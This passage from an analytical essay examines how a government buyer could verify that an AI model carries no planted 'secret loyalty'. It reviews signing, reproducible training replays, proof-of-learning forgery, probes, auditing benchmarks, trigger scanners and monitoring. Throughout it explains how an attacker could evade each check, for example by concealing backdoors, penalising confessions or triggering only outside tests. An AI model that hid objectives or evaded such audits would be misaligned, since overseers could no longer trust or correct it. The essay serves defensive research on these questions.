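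Physical security isn't enough if the chips have flaws that software can exploit. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes a flaw, disclosed in April 2026, that let a malicious cloud host forge attestation reports on AMD servers without touching the hardware. AMD issued firmware updates, and the article advises customers to check with their cloud provider that it has installed them, so customers must again trust the provider.

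### Who holds the signing keys

None of these checks detects a loyalty that someone trained into the model before the first signature. The hashes would match at every handover, and the server's chips would correctly confirm that the approved model was running. Investigators can still use the signatures to find out who vouched for the file, and signing makes it much harder to swap the model after an audit.

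An executive who controls the signing keys can approve any model, including a second version made only for the agency. Requiring several people to sign makes this harder. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that more than one party authorise a model before deployment and that someone independently check that the deployed version matches the authorised checkpoint.

Suppose three people hold keys and any two must sign. If an attacker has a 10% chance of compromising each person, independently of the others, the chance of getting at least two signatures is:

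3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

With a single key holder it would be 10%. But the calculation fails if an executive can give orders to two of the three key holders, because their decisions are then not independent. At least one required signature should therefore come from outside the company, preferably from the examiner that audited the model. The examiner would sign the hash of the file it audited, and the agency's server would not load any file without that signature.

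A public log makes secret signing harder. Sigstore can record signatures in a log that lets outsiders detect changes to old entries. If the agency's server accepts only logged signatures, an executive who signs a special version leaves an entry that employees, rival companies or the examiner could notice. The entry needs to contain only the hash and the signer's identity, so it doesn't expose the weights.

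The log helps only if somebody monitors it. A vendor that signs dozens of versions a month could hide one more among them, so the contract should require the vendor to state what each entry is for. OMS also works with private Sigstore installations, where the vendor could run the log itself. An executive might then be able to order staff to replace the whole log, and the agency would notice only if it or the examiner had kept an earlier copy.

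## Repeating a training run to check it

A signature on the finished weights shows who vouched for them, but not how they were produced. An examiner can check whether the declared training produced them by running it again and comparing the results. Repeating a whole frontier run would cost about as much as the original, so an examiner would usually repeat only a sample of it. Even a sample can be checked this way only if the same training gives the same result each time, and normally the results differ.

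### What "reproducible" can mean

In the strictest sense of reproducing a training run, the second run produces exactly the same bits as the first. The hashes then match, and the examiner doesn't have to decide how much difference to accept. In a looser sense, the new weights fall within some tolerance of the old ones. In the loosest sense, the two models only behave alike, for example by getting similar test scores.

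Checking that a rerun produces a model with similar behaviour is nearly useless for finding a narrow secret loyalty, because a model with such a loyalty behaves normally whenever the condition that triggers it is absent. Honest reruns also produce models that differ in their details. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) point out in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* that training on different types of GPU can produce models with similar overall accuracy but very different individual predictions.

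Buyers should also ask what a vendor means by "deterministic". *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for a computation that gives the same result every time on the same machine, and reserves "reproducible" for one that gives the same bits on different hardware. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), PyTorch, a common program for training models, can make training repeatable on one platform and one release, but generally not across GPU designs or software versions. An examiner who arrives three years later may therefore need chips that the vendor has since replaced.

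### Why large runs drift

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after almost every operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first and then adds 100, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

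Training consists largely of such sums. A GPU splits each one among thousands of parallel threads, and different GPUs split it differently. Even a single GPU can produce different results if its threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Once one weight differs in its last digit, every later update starts from slightly different weights, and the difference between the runs can grow.

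Restarts also make a training run harder to repeat. If a machine fails and the run resumes on fewer GPUs, ordinary data-loading programs supply the documents in a different order. Restarting with the same random seed doesn't necessarily help, because different chips generate different random numbers from the same seed.

Reinforcement learning is even harder to repeat, because the model generates its own training data. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the order in which a server adds numbers often depends on how busy it is. A different order can change the result slightly, which can change one word of an answer and everything after it. Developers also tend to use one program to generate the answers and another to train on them, and *Detent* (2026) notes that the two programs compute different probabilities for the same tokens.

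### What repeatable training costs

Repeatability on one kind of hardware now looks practical. The Chinese company DeepSeek claims in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it fixed the order of sums throughout pre-training, post-training and serving "with minimal performance overhead". *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites earlier work in which fixing the order slowed matrix multiplication, the main operation in these models, by about 20%. DeepSeek wanted repeatability for debugging and stable training, but an examiner could also use it to check a training run.

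Getting the same bits on different hardware takes much more computing time. Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn, a company that builds tools for training on other people's computers, trained Open-1B, a model with 1.61 billion weights, in 29.5 days on 48 H100 GPUs. Their software adds numbers in the same order on every chip, computes each random number directly from the seed and its position, and feeds in the data in an order that doesn't depend on the number of GPUs. They estimate that this takes about five times as much computing time as ordinary optimised training. That estimate leaves out the hash they computed at every step. With the hash included, their speed measurements imply a slowdown of nearly seven times.

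Srivastava and colleagues showed how the trainer and the examiner can use different GPUs without forcing every sum into the same order. Both train with extra digits and then round, which removes most differences. When a number is close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down, the trainer records which way it was rounded, and the examiner rounds it the same way. This produced identical weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU, but the largest model they tried, GPT-2, has only 117 million weights. *Hawkeye* (2026) instead imitates the matrix arithmetic of NVIDIA's chips, bit for bit, on ordinary processors. The examiner would then not need the same GPUs, though this method is presumably too slow for anything but short checks.

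### Replaying chosen segments

Banerjee and Aarne consider repeatable runs that outsiders can audit a promising direction, and cite Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* on the idea. For the agency's summarising model, a check could work like this:

1. Before training, the vendor gives the agency hashes of the data, the training program and its settings. The agency then supplies the random seed, so the vendor can't try many seeds and keep a convenient one. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data.
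2. During training, the vendor regularly saves a checkpoint and promptly sends the agency its hash. The checkpoint must include the optimiser state, the running averages that the program uses to size each update.
3. After training, the examiner picks segments between checkpoints at random.
4. The vendor supplies the starting checkpoint and the data for each segment. The examiner checks their hashes, repeats the training and compares the result with the next checkpoint.
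5. The examiner also confirms that the first checkpoint follows from the seed and that the last one is the model on offer.

Gensyn published a checkpoint for every 100 steps of Open-1B's 80,957-step training run. A typical step took 28 seconds on the whole cluster. At the same efficiency, a single H100 would need about 22 minutes to repeat one step and 37 hours to repeat the 100 steps between checkpoints. With the original cluster, an examiner could repeat a tenth of the run in under three days.

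Storage becomes a problem for larger models. With the number formats Gensyn used, a checkpoint takes about 10 bytes per weight, so the 810 checkpoints fill roughly 13 terabytes. A thousand checkpoints of a model with a trillion weights would fill 10 petabytes. The vendor has to keep every checkpoint until the examiner has chosen which segments to repeat, since deleting any early would reveal which segments are safe to alter.

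Reinforcement learning needs an extra check. The examiner can treat the vendor's record of every answer and score as ordinary training data and replay the updates, but the vendor could have passed off an answer written by a person as the model's own. The examiner should therefore use the declared checkpoint to regenerate some of the answers. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical outputs when the chip model, software, number format and division of work among GPUs stayed the same. The vendor would also have to record how many requests the server processed together, because that can change the result.

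If the examiner reports a mismatch, the vendor may blame the examiner. Srivastava and colleagues describe a procedure for settling such disputes, in which the auditor repeats the whole run. Each side arranges its checkpoint hashes in a Merkle tree, where every hash summarises the two below it and the top one summarises the whole run. If the top hashes differ, the two sides compare hashes down the tree until they find the first checkpoint where they disagree, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 checkpoints. A judge then has to rerun only the segment leading up to that checkpoint. A vendor that refuses to reveal a hash in time fails the audit.

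### What a sample catches

Suppose the run has N segments, the vendor altered k of them, and the examiner replays n at random. If every replay of an altered segment exposes it, the chance of catching the vendor is:

P(caught) = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 1,000 segments and 100 replays, the examiner catches 10 altered segments about 65% of the time, but a single altered segment only 10% of the time. As a detection rate, 10% is weak: in the earlier example, it cut the buyer's estimated risk only from 1% to 0.90%. To catch a single altered segment 95% of the time, the examiner would have to replay 950 of them.

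An attacker would therefore try to fit all the poisoned data into one segment, which may have plenty of room. Each step in the main phase of Open-1B's training used 4.7 million tokens, while the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments totaled about 420,000 tokens. Lamerton and Roger's 60,237 conversations, if they averaged 500 tokens, would fill six or seven of the hundred steps in a segment. The model might forget such concentrated data during later training, so the attacker would probably choose a late segment.

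The examiner should always replay the last segments of each stage, and all of post-training if possible, and sample only the rest. Shorter segments wouldn't help, because an examiner who replays a tenth of the run has a one-in-ten chance of replaying a single altered segment, whatever the segment length. Ten agencies that bought the same model could cover the whole run by each replaying a different tenth. If each picked its tenth independently, they would still miss a single altered segment about 35% of the time.

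### Proof-of-learning and the cost of tolerance

These figures assume that replays match exactly. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, designed a check for training that drifts. They wanted to settle disputes over who had trained a model, and to check training that a company had farmed out to other people's computers. The trainer logs the data, the settings and periodic copies of the weights. The verifier repeats some of the steps and accepts the log if each result is close enough:

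distance(logged weights, recomputed weights) ≤ ε

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log would take at least as much computation as training the model. This would deter a thief who wants to claim someone else's model without the expense of training one, but it gives a government little assurance. A vendor with a loyalty to hide has already trained the model once and may be willing to do that much computation again. The vendor also controls the random choices that Jia and colleagues assumed a forger wouldn't know.

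Srivastava and colleagues cite several later papers showing that people can forge these logs by exploiting the allowance for drift. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes replacing examples in the log with others that would have produced almost the same update. A vendor could try to train on a conversation about the minister and log an innocent one in its place. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) explains that this is hard to rule out because the test reduces all the differences between two sets of weights to a single distance, so many different models can pass.

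*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) notes that verifiers can save time by using a rule of thumb to choose which updates to check. A vendor that knows the rule can put the poison in updates that won't be checked, so random selection is safer.

Tolerance weakens the sampling result. If an altered segment has only an even chance of exceeding ε, the chance of catching 10 altered segments falls from 65% to about 40%. If the vendor keeps every change below ε, the examiner has no chance of catching any of them, even by replaying the whole run.

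Small changes can also add up. The examiner starts each segment from the vendor's own checkpoint, so each check measures only the deviation added in that segment. A vendor that pushed the weights by almost ε in the same direction in all 1,000 segments could move them by nearly 1,000ε, if training didn't undo the changes. Accidental errors of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 32ε. *Hawkeye* warns that a malicious provider might hide harmful changes in this way, and that nobody has shown that such tolerances are secure against an adversary. An agency checking for a secret loyalty should therefore require a bit-for-bit match.

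Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed another kind of evidence in 2023. Their training-data proof relies on temporary overfitting, in which a model briefly does unusually well on examples it has just seen. If a checkpoint shows no such effect for the data the vendor says it has just used, the log is suspect. Srivastava and colleagues say the method resists several known attacks on proof-of-learning, but applies only to supervised learning and depends on an effect that may not always occur. Donaghy and colleagues object that it gives only probabilistic evidence and could miss the few examples needed for a backdoor. The method seems better suited to catching a vendor that invented a large part of its log.

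### Cryptographic proofs

A vendor can use a zero-knowledge proof to convince an examiner that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the weights or the data. Such a proof for a training run would remove the need to choose between trusting the vendor and giving the vendor's secrets to an examiner. Nobody has produced one for the full training of a modern language model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares its own system with several earlier ones, and *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers a limited form of fine-tuning.

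| System | What it proves | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| zkPoT | Training of a simple statistical model | About 1,000 weights |
| Confidential-DPproof | Training of a simple statistical model with a stated privacy guarantee | 41,000 weights |
| ZKAudit | Training steps of an image model | 3.5 million weights |
| Kaizen | Training steps of an image model | 10.1 million weights |
| VeriLoRA | LoRA fine-tuning, with the original weights frozen | 13 billion weights |
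| zkLLMPoT | The score of a finished model on chosen text | 13 billion weights |

Kaizen needs 882 seconds to prove one training step for a model less than a hundredth the size of Open-1B. At that rate, proving as many steps as Open-1B took would take more than two years. VeriLoRA can handle much larger models because it doesn't have to prove how the original weights were trained, but this means it wouldn't detect a loyalty already in them.

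zkLLMPoT proves a model's test score and covers none of its training, so its time estimate is easy to misread. Liang and colleagues estimate 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights by adding up benchmarks of separate operations. The vendor commits to a set of weights, the examiner then chooses the test text, and the vendor proves what score those weights get. This could stop a vendor from changing the model after seeing the test. But a good score on text that doesn't activate the loyalty is weak evidence that the model has none, and Liang and colleagues warn against reading the certificate as a broader guarantee of safety or provenance.

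### What outsiders can repeat today

The developers of OLMo, Apertus, Marin and Pythia have published their models' weights, training data and recipes. Donaghy and colleagues say that someone with enough computers could follow one of these recipes and get a similar model, but not a bit-for-bit copy. An outsider could therefore confirm that a recipe is plausible but could not rule out a small undeclared addition.

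*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* describes how Chen and colleagues exactly reproduced six open-source deep-learning models and one commercial one. The cost of retraining is a major obstacle to doing the same for large language models, unlike these other kinds of model.

Open-1B goes further than the other open models because Gensyn also released the step-by-step hashes and a program that lets anyone replay a step on ordinary hardware. Gensyn's engineers repeated some steps after restarts and compared the hashes, but their report gives no results from outside auditors. The report says a single final hash "definitively proves" how Gensyn trained the model, but that would be true only after people had replayed every step. It also describes the arithmetic library behind the replays as proprietary, so an examiner would want to inspect that library, or write an independent version, before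 relying on it.

Open-1B is also far too weak for the agency's work of summarising intercepts, so for now it is more useful for training examiners. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, it scores 25.9%, about what guessing would give. It averages 25.4 on a wider set of tests, against 31.9 for a similar-sized OLMo model trained on ten times as much text. Banerjee and Aarne put frontier models at hundreds of billions or trillions of weights, so Open-1B is at least a hundred times smaller.

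### A faithful copy of a poisoned recipe

Repeating every declared training step and getting an identical model proves that the declared recipe produced the original. This check would expose an employee who added undeclared conversations to post-training, or a manager who ordered an undeclared stage. It can't show that the recipe itself is harmless. If the declared data contains poisoned examples that look innocent, the repeated run will reproduce the secret loyalty too.

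Donaghy and colleagues overstate their case when they write that an audit makes it certain which biases a model may have. Open-1B learned from roughly 295 million documents from four public collections, and Gensyn relied mostly on the filters that the collections' creators had applied. One collection contains 27 million files of public code, the kind of source in which Pliny the Liberator planted text for DeepSeek. An auditor could replay Open-1B's entire training run, match every hash and still not know whether anyone had planted text in those files.

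## Auditing a model for hidden objectives

An examiner who can't find planted text among 27 million code files can still look for its effects on the finished model. In an audit for hidden objectives, the examiner tests the model's behavior, inspects its internal workings, and searches the training data to follow up on suspicious results. Researchers have tested such audits by planting objectives in models and seeing whether examiners find them. Some methods found every planted backdoor and others found none. The results depended mainly on what the examiner already knew and how hard the planter had worked to hide the backdoor.

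### The steps of an audit

An audit of the agency's summarising model might go like this:

1. The agency, the vendor and the examiner agree which file the examiner will test, identified by its hash, and what the examiner may do with it.
2. The examiner lists plausible principals, such as foreign leaders, the vendor's executives and officials of the buying government, and the situations in which each would want help.
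3. The examiner tries to provoke a loyalty, both by asking about it and by setting up those situations.
4. The examiner inspects the weights and the activations, which are the numbers that each layer of the model passes to the next as it processes text.
5. The examiner searches the training data for anything connected with the suspicions so far.
6. The examiner reports the findings, the principals and situations covered, the number of trials, and the audit's detection rate.

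The behavioural tests should resemble the agency's real work. The examiner could take 20 old packets of intercepts and add three items to each that incriminate the foreign minister, then make a second set in which the items incriminate another minister of the same rank. Suppose an honest model omits such items from 10% of its summaries in either set, while a model loyal to the foreign minister omits them from 70% in the first set and 10% in the second. The loyal model would omit the items from about 14 summaries in the first set and about 2 in the second, a gap that chance would almost never produce. If the loyalty raised the omission rate only to 15%, the examiner would need about 700 packets in each set to detect it reliably.

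### Questions, prefills and automated auditors

Lamerton and Roger tried five black-box techniques on their loyal Qwen models:

- In direct interrogation, the examiner asks the model whom it is loyal to, when and how.
- In an assistant prefill, the examiner writes the opening of the model's answer, stops just before the revealing word, and lets the model continue.
- A scratchpad prefill does the same with text that looks like the model's private notes.
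- In base-model generation, the examiner removes the chat formatting and has the model continue raw text, such as "The assistant has a secret loyalty to".
- With model-completed user turns, the examiner writes the opening message and the model then writes both sides of the conversation.

For each technique they wrote ten prompts and collected three answers to each. None of the techniques worked without the politician's name, even when the prompts described the activation condition. Once the prompts included the name, some answers revealed the loyalty:

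| Technique, with the principal known | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct interrogation | 10% | 17% | 10% |
| Assistant prefill | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Scratchpad prefill | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Base-model generation | 3% | 0% | 13% |
| Model-completed user turns | 10% | 0% | 7% |

These percentages are shares of answers, not of models. Interrogation exposed each model at least three times in 30 answers, so an examiner with the right name might need only a few dozen questions. Recognising a true confession is harder, because models under this kind of pressure often confess to hidden objectives that nobody trained into them. Lamerton and Roger's automated judge was given the exact loyalty to look for, yet when they checked the 106 transcripts it flagged by hand, they confirmed only 71. An examiner who doesn't already know the loyalty can't make that check.

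Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an open-source tool in which one model holds long conversations with the model under audit and another scores the transcripts. Loyal and untrained models scored much the same unless Petri was given both the principal and the condition. With both, the loyal behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of conversations, but the smallest untrained model also produced loyal-looking output, as the earlier false-alarm figures showed. Comparing principals gave a clearer result. When they ran the five static techniques with full knowledge on the 7-billion-weight model, it gave loyal answers 18% of the time for the true principal and 4% to 8% of the time for four other politicians.

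Poisoned conversations and their counterexamples made up most of those models' training data. A careful attacker would dilute them, so Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7-billion-weight models on mixtures with a much larger share of ordinary conversations. They also tested searching the training data by giving Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, 100 random conversations from each mixture and asking it to rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5.

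| Poisoned share of the data | Loyalty active when it should be | Exposed by interrogation, principal known | Conversations rated 5 that were poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 1 answer in 30 | 5 of 7 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 1 answer in 30 | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 0 answers in 30 | 1 of 3 (33%) |

The other four techniques found nothing in these models. Dilution therefore seems to have made the attack slightly less reliable while removing nearly all of the black-box evidence available to the examiner. The size of the effect is uncertain because each test used only 30 answers.

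The data search did much better. Even at the lowest share, a person who read the three worst-rated conversations would have found a poisoned one. But this poison was obvious because it showed an assistant encouraging violence. A training example in which a summary omits three intercepts would look normal to a monitor that didn't compare the summary with the intercepts. Lamerton and Roger also warn that attacks like Phantom Transfer could evade the monitor entirely. If a pre-training set had 250 poisoned documents among many millions, a random sample of 100 would almost certainly include none of them. In the abstract of the version for ICML, a machine learning conference, Lamerton and Roger conclude that black-box techniques probably need to be combined with both data monitoring and white-box audits.

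### Reading the model's activations

A linear probe is the simplest white-box tool. The examiner records activations from inputs that make the model misbehave and from inputs that don't, and averages each group. The difference between the two averages is a direction, and the probe scores any new activation by how far it points that way:

score = activation · (average when misbehaving − average otherwise)

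Interest in probes grew out of *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper in which Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and found that safety training did not remove them. Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour, could even hide a backdoor. Later that year, MacDiarmid and colleagues showed that simple probes could detect when these models were about to act on their backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the result as an AUROC above 99%, meaning that the probe would score a randomly chosen triggered case higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time. Some of the probes worked even though the researchers had built them from generic pairs of statements that contained no information about the trigger.

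This is the best evidence that white-box access could reveal what black-box tests miss, but the probes detected a backdoor that was about to act, so an examiner auditing a model before purchase would still have to supply an input that triggers it. A probe may be more useful on the agency's live server, where it could check the model's activations each night and raise an alarm when the minister's intercepts arrive. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cautions that training the backdoor against a known probe might let an attacker evade it.

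TrojAI, the largest government programme in this field, also tested probes. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began it in 2020 to find hidden backdoors, which it called trojans. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes probes on 40 language models with fixed triggers and fixed responses. The best probe for each trojan had an average AUROC of 0.935. The average was 0.998 for models trained to give the response straight after the trigger, but 0.865 for models trained with the response anywhere later in the text. A loyalty that affects which facts appear across a two-page summary is presumably closer to the harder case. The researchers also trained their probes on inputs containing the trigger, and an examiner wouldn't have those inputs.

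A sparse autoencoder doesn't need such examples. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few "features" out of many thousands. People can label a feature by looking at the words that activate it, and the TrojAI researchers found features for quantities, past time and music. An examiner might hope to find a feature for the foreign minister that is active on unrelated text.

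Reese and colleagues tested this on a small question-answering model with the trigger word "playfully". If the autoencoder had learned a feature for the trojan, the trigger should have changed the active features more in the poisoned model than in a clean one, and a harmless control word, "talkative", should not have. The control word had a similar effect, so the test gave no evidence of a trojan feature. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports better results with triggers that made models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights continue English prompts in French or German. Its features separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly, but the researchers already knew the triggers. The features that detected a trigger also did not necessarily control the behaviour, so switching one off might leave the backdoor working.

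### Human teams and AuditBench

In 2025 Marks and colleagues tested whole audits, letting people choose their own techniques. They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, or seeking high scores from the system that grades its answers in training rather than doing what users want, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams with different levels of access searched for the objective without being told what it was, and three found it. Lamerton and Roger note that sparse autoencoders could recover the objective, but questioning the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. In another auditing exercise that year, Taylor and colleagues made some models deliberately underperform on tests, and teams with only black-box access could not identify which ones.

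Three of the four teams succeeded, which is encouraging, but they all audited the same model, and a team can't repeat an audit once it knows the hidden objective. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an automated investigator instead of human teams and built 56 models for it to audit. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is to subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Another, which resembles a narrow loyalty, is to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally.

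The investigator, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, chatted with each model, used one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues counted an audit as a success if any guess was right, and ran 16 audits for each model and tool.

| What the investigator could use | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and raw text completion, with varied prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
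| Chat and model-written user messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefills, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Chat and transcripts of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Steering means adding a direction to the model's activations while it writes, here to try to make it more honest. It did harm because the steered models often produced false confessions of faults, and the investigator followed these false leads. The helper mattered because the investigator used its tools badly without it. For example, the investigator never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the audits where it was available.

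The model that favours Anthropic's researchers shows how an examiner might find a principal without guessing the name. The investigator rarely discovered the favouritism through chat, and no white-box tool helped. But when the investigator had the model write users' messages, it wrote messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training data contained many such users. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another. The agency's examiner could likewise have the summarising model write packets of intercepts and check which officials appear unusually often.

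Lamerton and Roger found nothing with a similar technique unless they named the principal. They used only 30 conversations, seeded with questions about loyalty, whereas the AuditBench helper could generate 100 varied contexts at a time. They also tested different models, so it isn't clear which difference matters. Running the AuditBench version on the loyal Qwen models would help settle this.

AuditBench also shows that audit success depends heavily on how the attacker trains the model. The models that were easiest to audit had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and had then learned to deny it from examples of denials. Averaged over the tools, audits of these models succeeded 51.3% of the time. The hardest had learned their behaviour from example conversations, followed by training that explicitly penalised confessions. Audits of these succeeded 22.2% of the time on average,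 and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, so an attacker who has read the paper would choose this method.

White-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger concealment training. This isn't a fair test of what a skilled person could do with the weights, because most of the tools read activations from 50 generic prompts and a small model interpreted the results. Sheshadri and colleagues say the gap between what a tool could reveal and what an automated investigator learns from it may narrow as investigators improve. But they warn that their planted behaviours may be easier to find than more diffuse ones.

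### Searching for the trigger itself

Some scanners look directly for a backdoor's trigger, and the TrojAI teams developed two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, but Reese and colleagues found that it worked best on small models with reference models for comparison, and much less well on large ones. Trigger inversion works backwards from misbehaviour to an input that causes it. It was arguably the programme's most successful approach, but it takes much more computing.

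Reese and colleagues call the traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for language models, because these models have so many possible inputs and a trigger can be so abstract. They also found "natural trojans", weaknesses that a model picks up by itself from misleading patterns in its training data, so finding a trigger doesn't prove that anyone planted it. Removing a planted trigger with certainty while keeping the model useful remains an unsolved problem.

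Microsoft has since built a scanner for language models, called *Trigger in the Haystack*. The scanner has the model generate text freely, which may lead it to repeat memorised pieces of the poisoned data, then collects recurring phrases and checks how each one affects the model's output and attention. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models backdoored to give a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. That is a strong result for the kind of backdoor it targets, though a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still clear all 13 about one time in 20.

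The scanner works only if the trigger appears in the generated text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this step on a model whose trigger was a user's obsession with Harry Potter. Only 1 of 512 generated texts was related to the trigger, and even that one would not have set off the backdoor. A loyalty that responds to evidence against a minister is more like that trigger than like a fixed phrase.

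Attackers can also adapt to a published scanner. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a method that reads a word of the trigger from the weights without running the model. The method succeeded on all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. When an attacker kept the backdoor out of the scanned layers and made a different kind of change to those layers, the method failed on all 16 backdoors, and the backdoors still worked.

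Clumsy poisoning may leave other signs. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for examiners who have the weights but neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model, found that some poisoned models scored oddly on tests of truthfulness and were generally easier to talk out of their safety rules. Checking for these signs takes little effort. However, Lamerton and Roger kept their loyal models almost identical to the originals in ordinary conversations by penalising any difference during training.

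### What the undetectability theorem proves

In 2022 the cryptographers Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that some backdoors are undetectable in a precise sense. Their more general result uses digital signatures. The attacker adds a hidden check to a model, so that:

- if the input carries a valid signature in its fine details, the model gives the attacker's chosen output;
- otherwise it gives exactly the output of the original model.

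An examiner who can only query the two models would have to forge the attacker's signature to find any difference between them. No feasible number of queries will do that if the signature scheme is secure. In principle, the construction works for any model, including a language model.

An examiner with the weights might notice the parts added to the network, so Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a white-box result, but only for some simple kinds of network with randomly chosen weights. The attacker picks weights that look random but conceal a key, and even an examiner with the complete network and its training data can't distinguish them from weights that were really chosen at random. The proof assumes that no computer can solve certain mathematical problems in a reasonable time.

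The theorem rules out a guarantee that black-box testing will find every backdoor. It does not prove that white-box audits of modern language models must fail, because nobody has extended the white-box result to models trained in the usual way. The trick with random numbers would also be hard to carry out in a repeatable training run where the agency supplies the seed.

The theorem also doesn't cover every secret loyalty. Its proof assumes an attacker who controls the input and can sign it. But the foreign minister doesn't write the intercepts, so a loyalty that protects him has to respond to ordinary text about arms shipments, which an examiner can also write. The theorem matters more for a loyalty that activates only when someone sends a password.

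### Models that behave differently in tests

Lamerton and Roger's activation condition required both a user with extreme views and evidence that the situation was real rather than a researcher's probe. The second requirement should worry any examiner. They attributed the loyalty's weaker showing in Petri's conversations to its narrowness. The drop was largest in the models trained on diluted poison, which showed the loyalty in only 3 of 300 Petri audits. An examiner sees the same harmless answers whether a model recognises a test or fails to recognise its trigger.

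A more capable model with a broad loyalty could make this judgment for itself. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* suggests looking for signs of actions that a model considers but doesn't take. For example, an examiner could check what probability the summarising model gives to leaving out the sentence about the minister, even when the model includes it. In 2025, Hua and colleagues worked on steering models that recognise tests so that they act as they would in deployment. However, the false confessions in AuditBench are a reason to treat steered answers with caution.

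The most practical defence is to make tests indistinguishable from real work. For months after the purchase, the agency could add altered packets to the nightly queue without telling the vendor. These packets would have to match real ones in length, format and timing.

A government could also have another model check every live summary, but this sort of monitoring fails when misconduct is rare. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) had two small models display ten kinds of hidden intention, including political and commercial manipulation, and tested whether detectors could spot them. They made the task easy by having the models show each intention openly in a single answer. Simple classifiers still failed badly on several kinds when the topic was new, and often flagged harmless answers that used similar wording. Language models used as judges did not solve the problem,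 even when they were larger or reasoned step by step.

Suppose 1 summary in 1,000 is doctored, and the monitor catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. In 10,000 summaries, it would raise 9 true alarms and about 200 false ones. An analyst could check those 209 summaries against their intercepts if they were spread over many nights, but a large department producing 10,000 summaries a day would soon stop checking them.

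### Are the principals few enough to list?

Defenders of auditing reasonably argue that secret loyalties are easier to find than other hidden objectives, because an examiner can list the plausible principals and a loyalty must show at some point to be useful to its principal. The examiner can also reject the model after one confirmed case, so the attacker succeeds only if every test misses the loyalty.

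Lamerton and Roger's numbers partly support this. If each answer to a question containing the right name has a 10% chance of exposing the loyalty, the chance that at least one of 30 answers exposes it is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. For a diluted model that exposes the loyalty in 1 answer in 30, the chance is 64%. Asking 30 questions about each of 100 candidates takes only 3,000 queries, which costs very little.

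The examiner would also collect invented confessions about many of the other 99 principals. To sort them out, the examiner has to test each candidate in situations where the loyalty might affect the model's behavior. With 100 principals, 50 possible conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, the audit needs 100,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger call brute-force search over even a moderately broad set of possibilities computationally prohibitive. An intelligence agency may be able to afford 100,000 automated conversations. But if the loyalty requires two of the 50 conditions together, the number rises to about 2.5 million, and the true condition may not be on the list.

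The defenders' case is therefore strongest for a buyer whose model does one job. The agency knows what its summaries cover and who would gain from a gap in them, so it can write a fairly short list of officials and kinds of evidence. The case is weakest for a general assistant used across a government. A list of principals also does little against a loyalty that only a password activates.

### Measuring an audit with planted loyalties

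No published detection rate will apply exactly to the agency's model. The agency can have a third party plant known loyalties in some copies of its model, give them to the examiner mixed with clean copies, and count how many the examiner finds. TrojAI used the same approach for years. Its organisers planted trojans, withheld test models from the competing teams, and published scores on a leaderboard run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

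The third party should follow a few rules:

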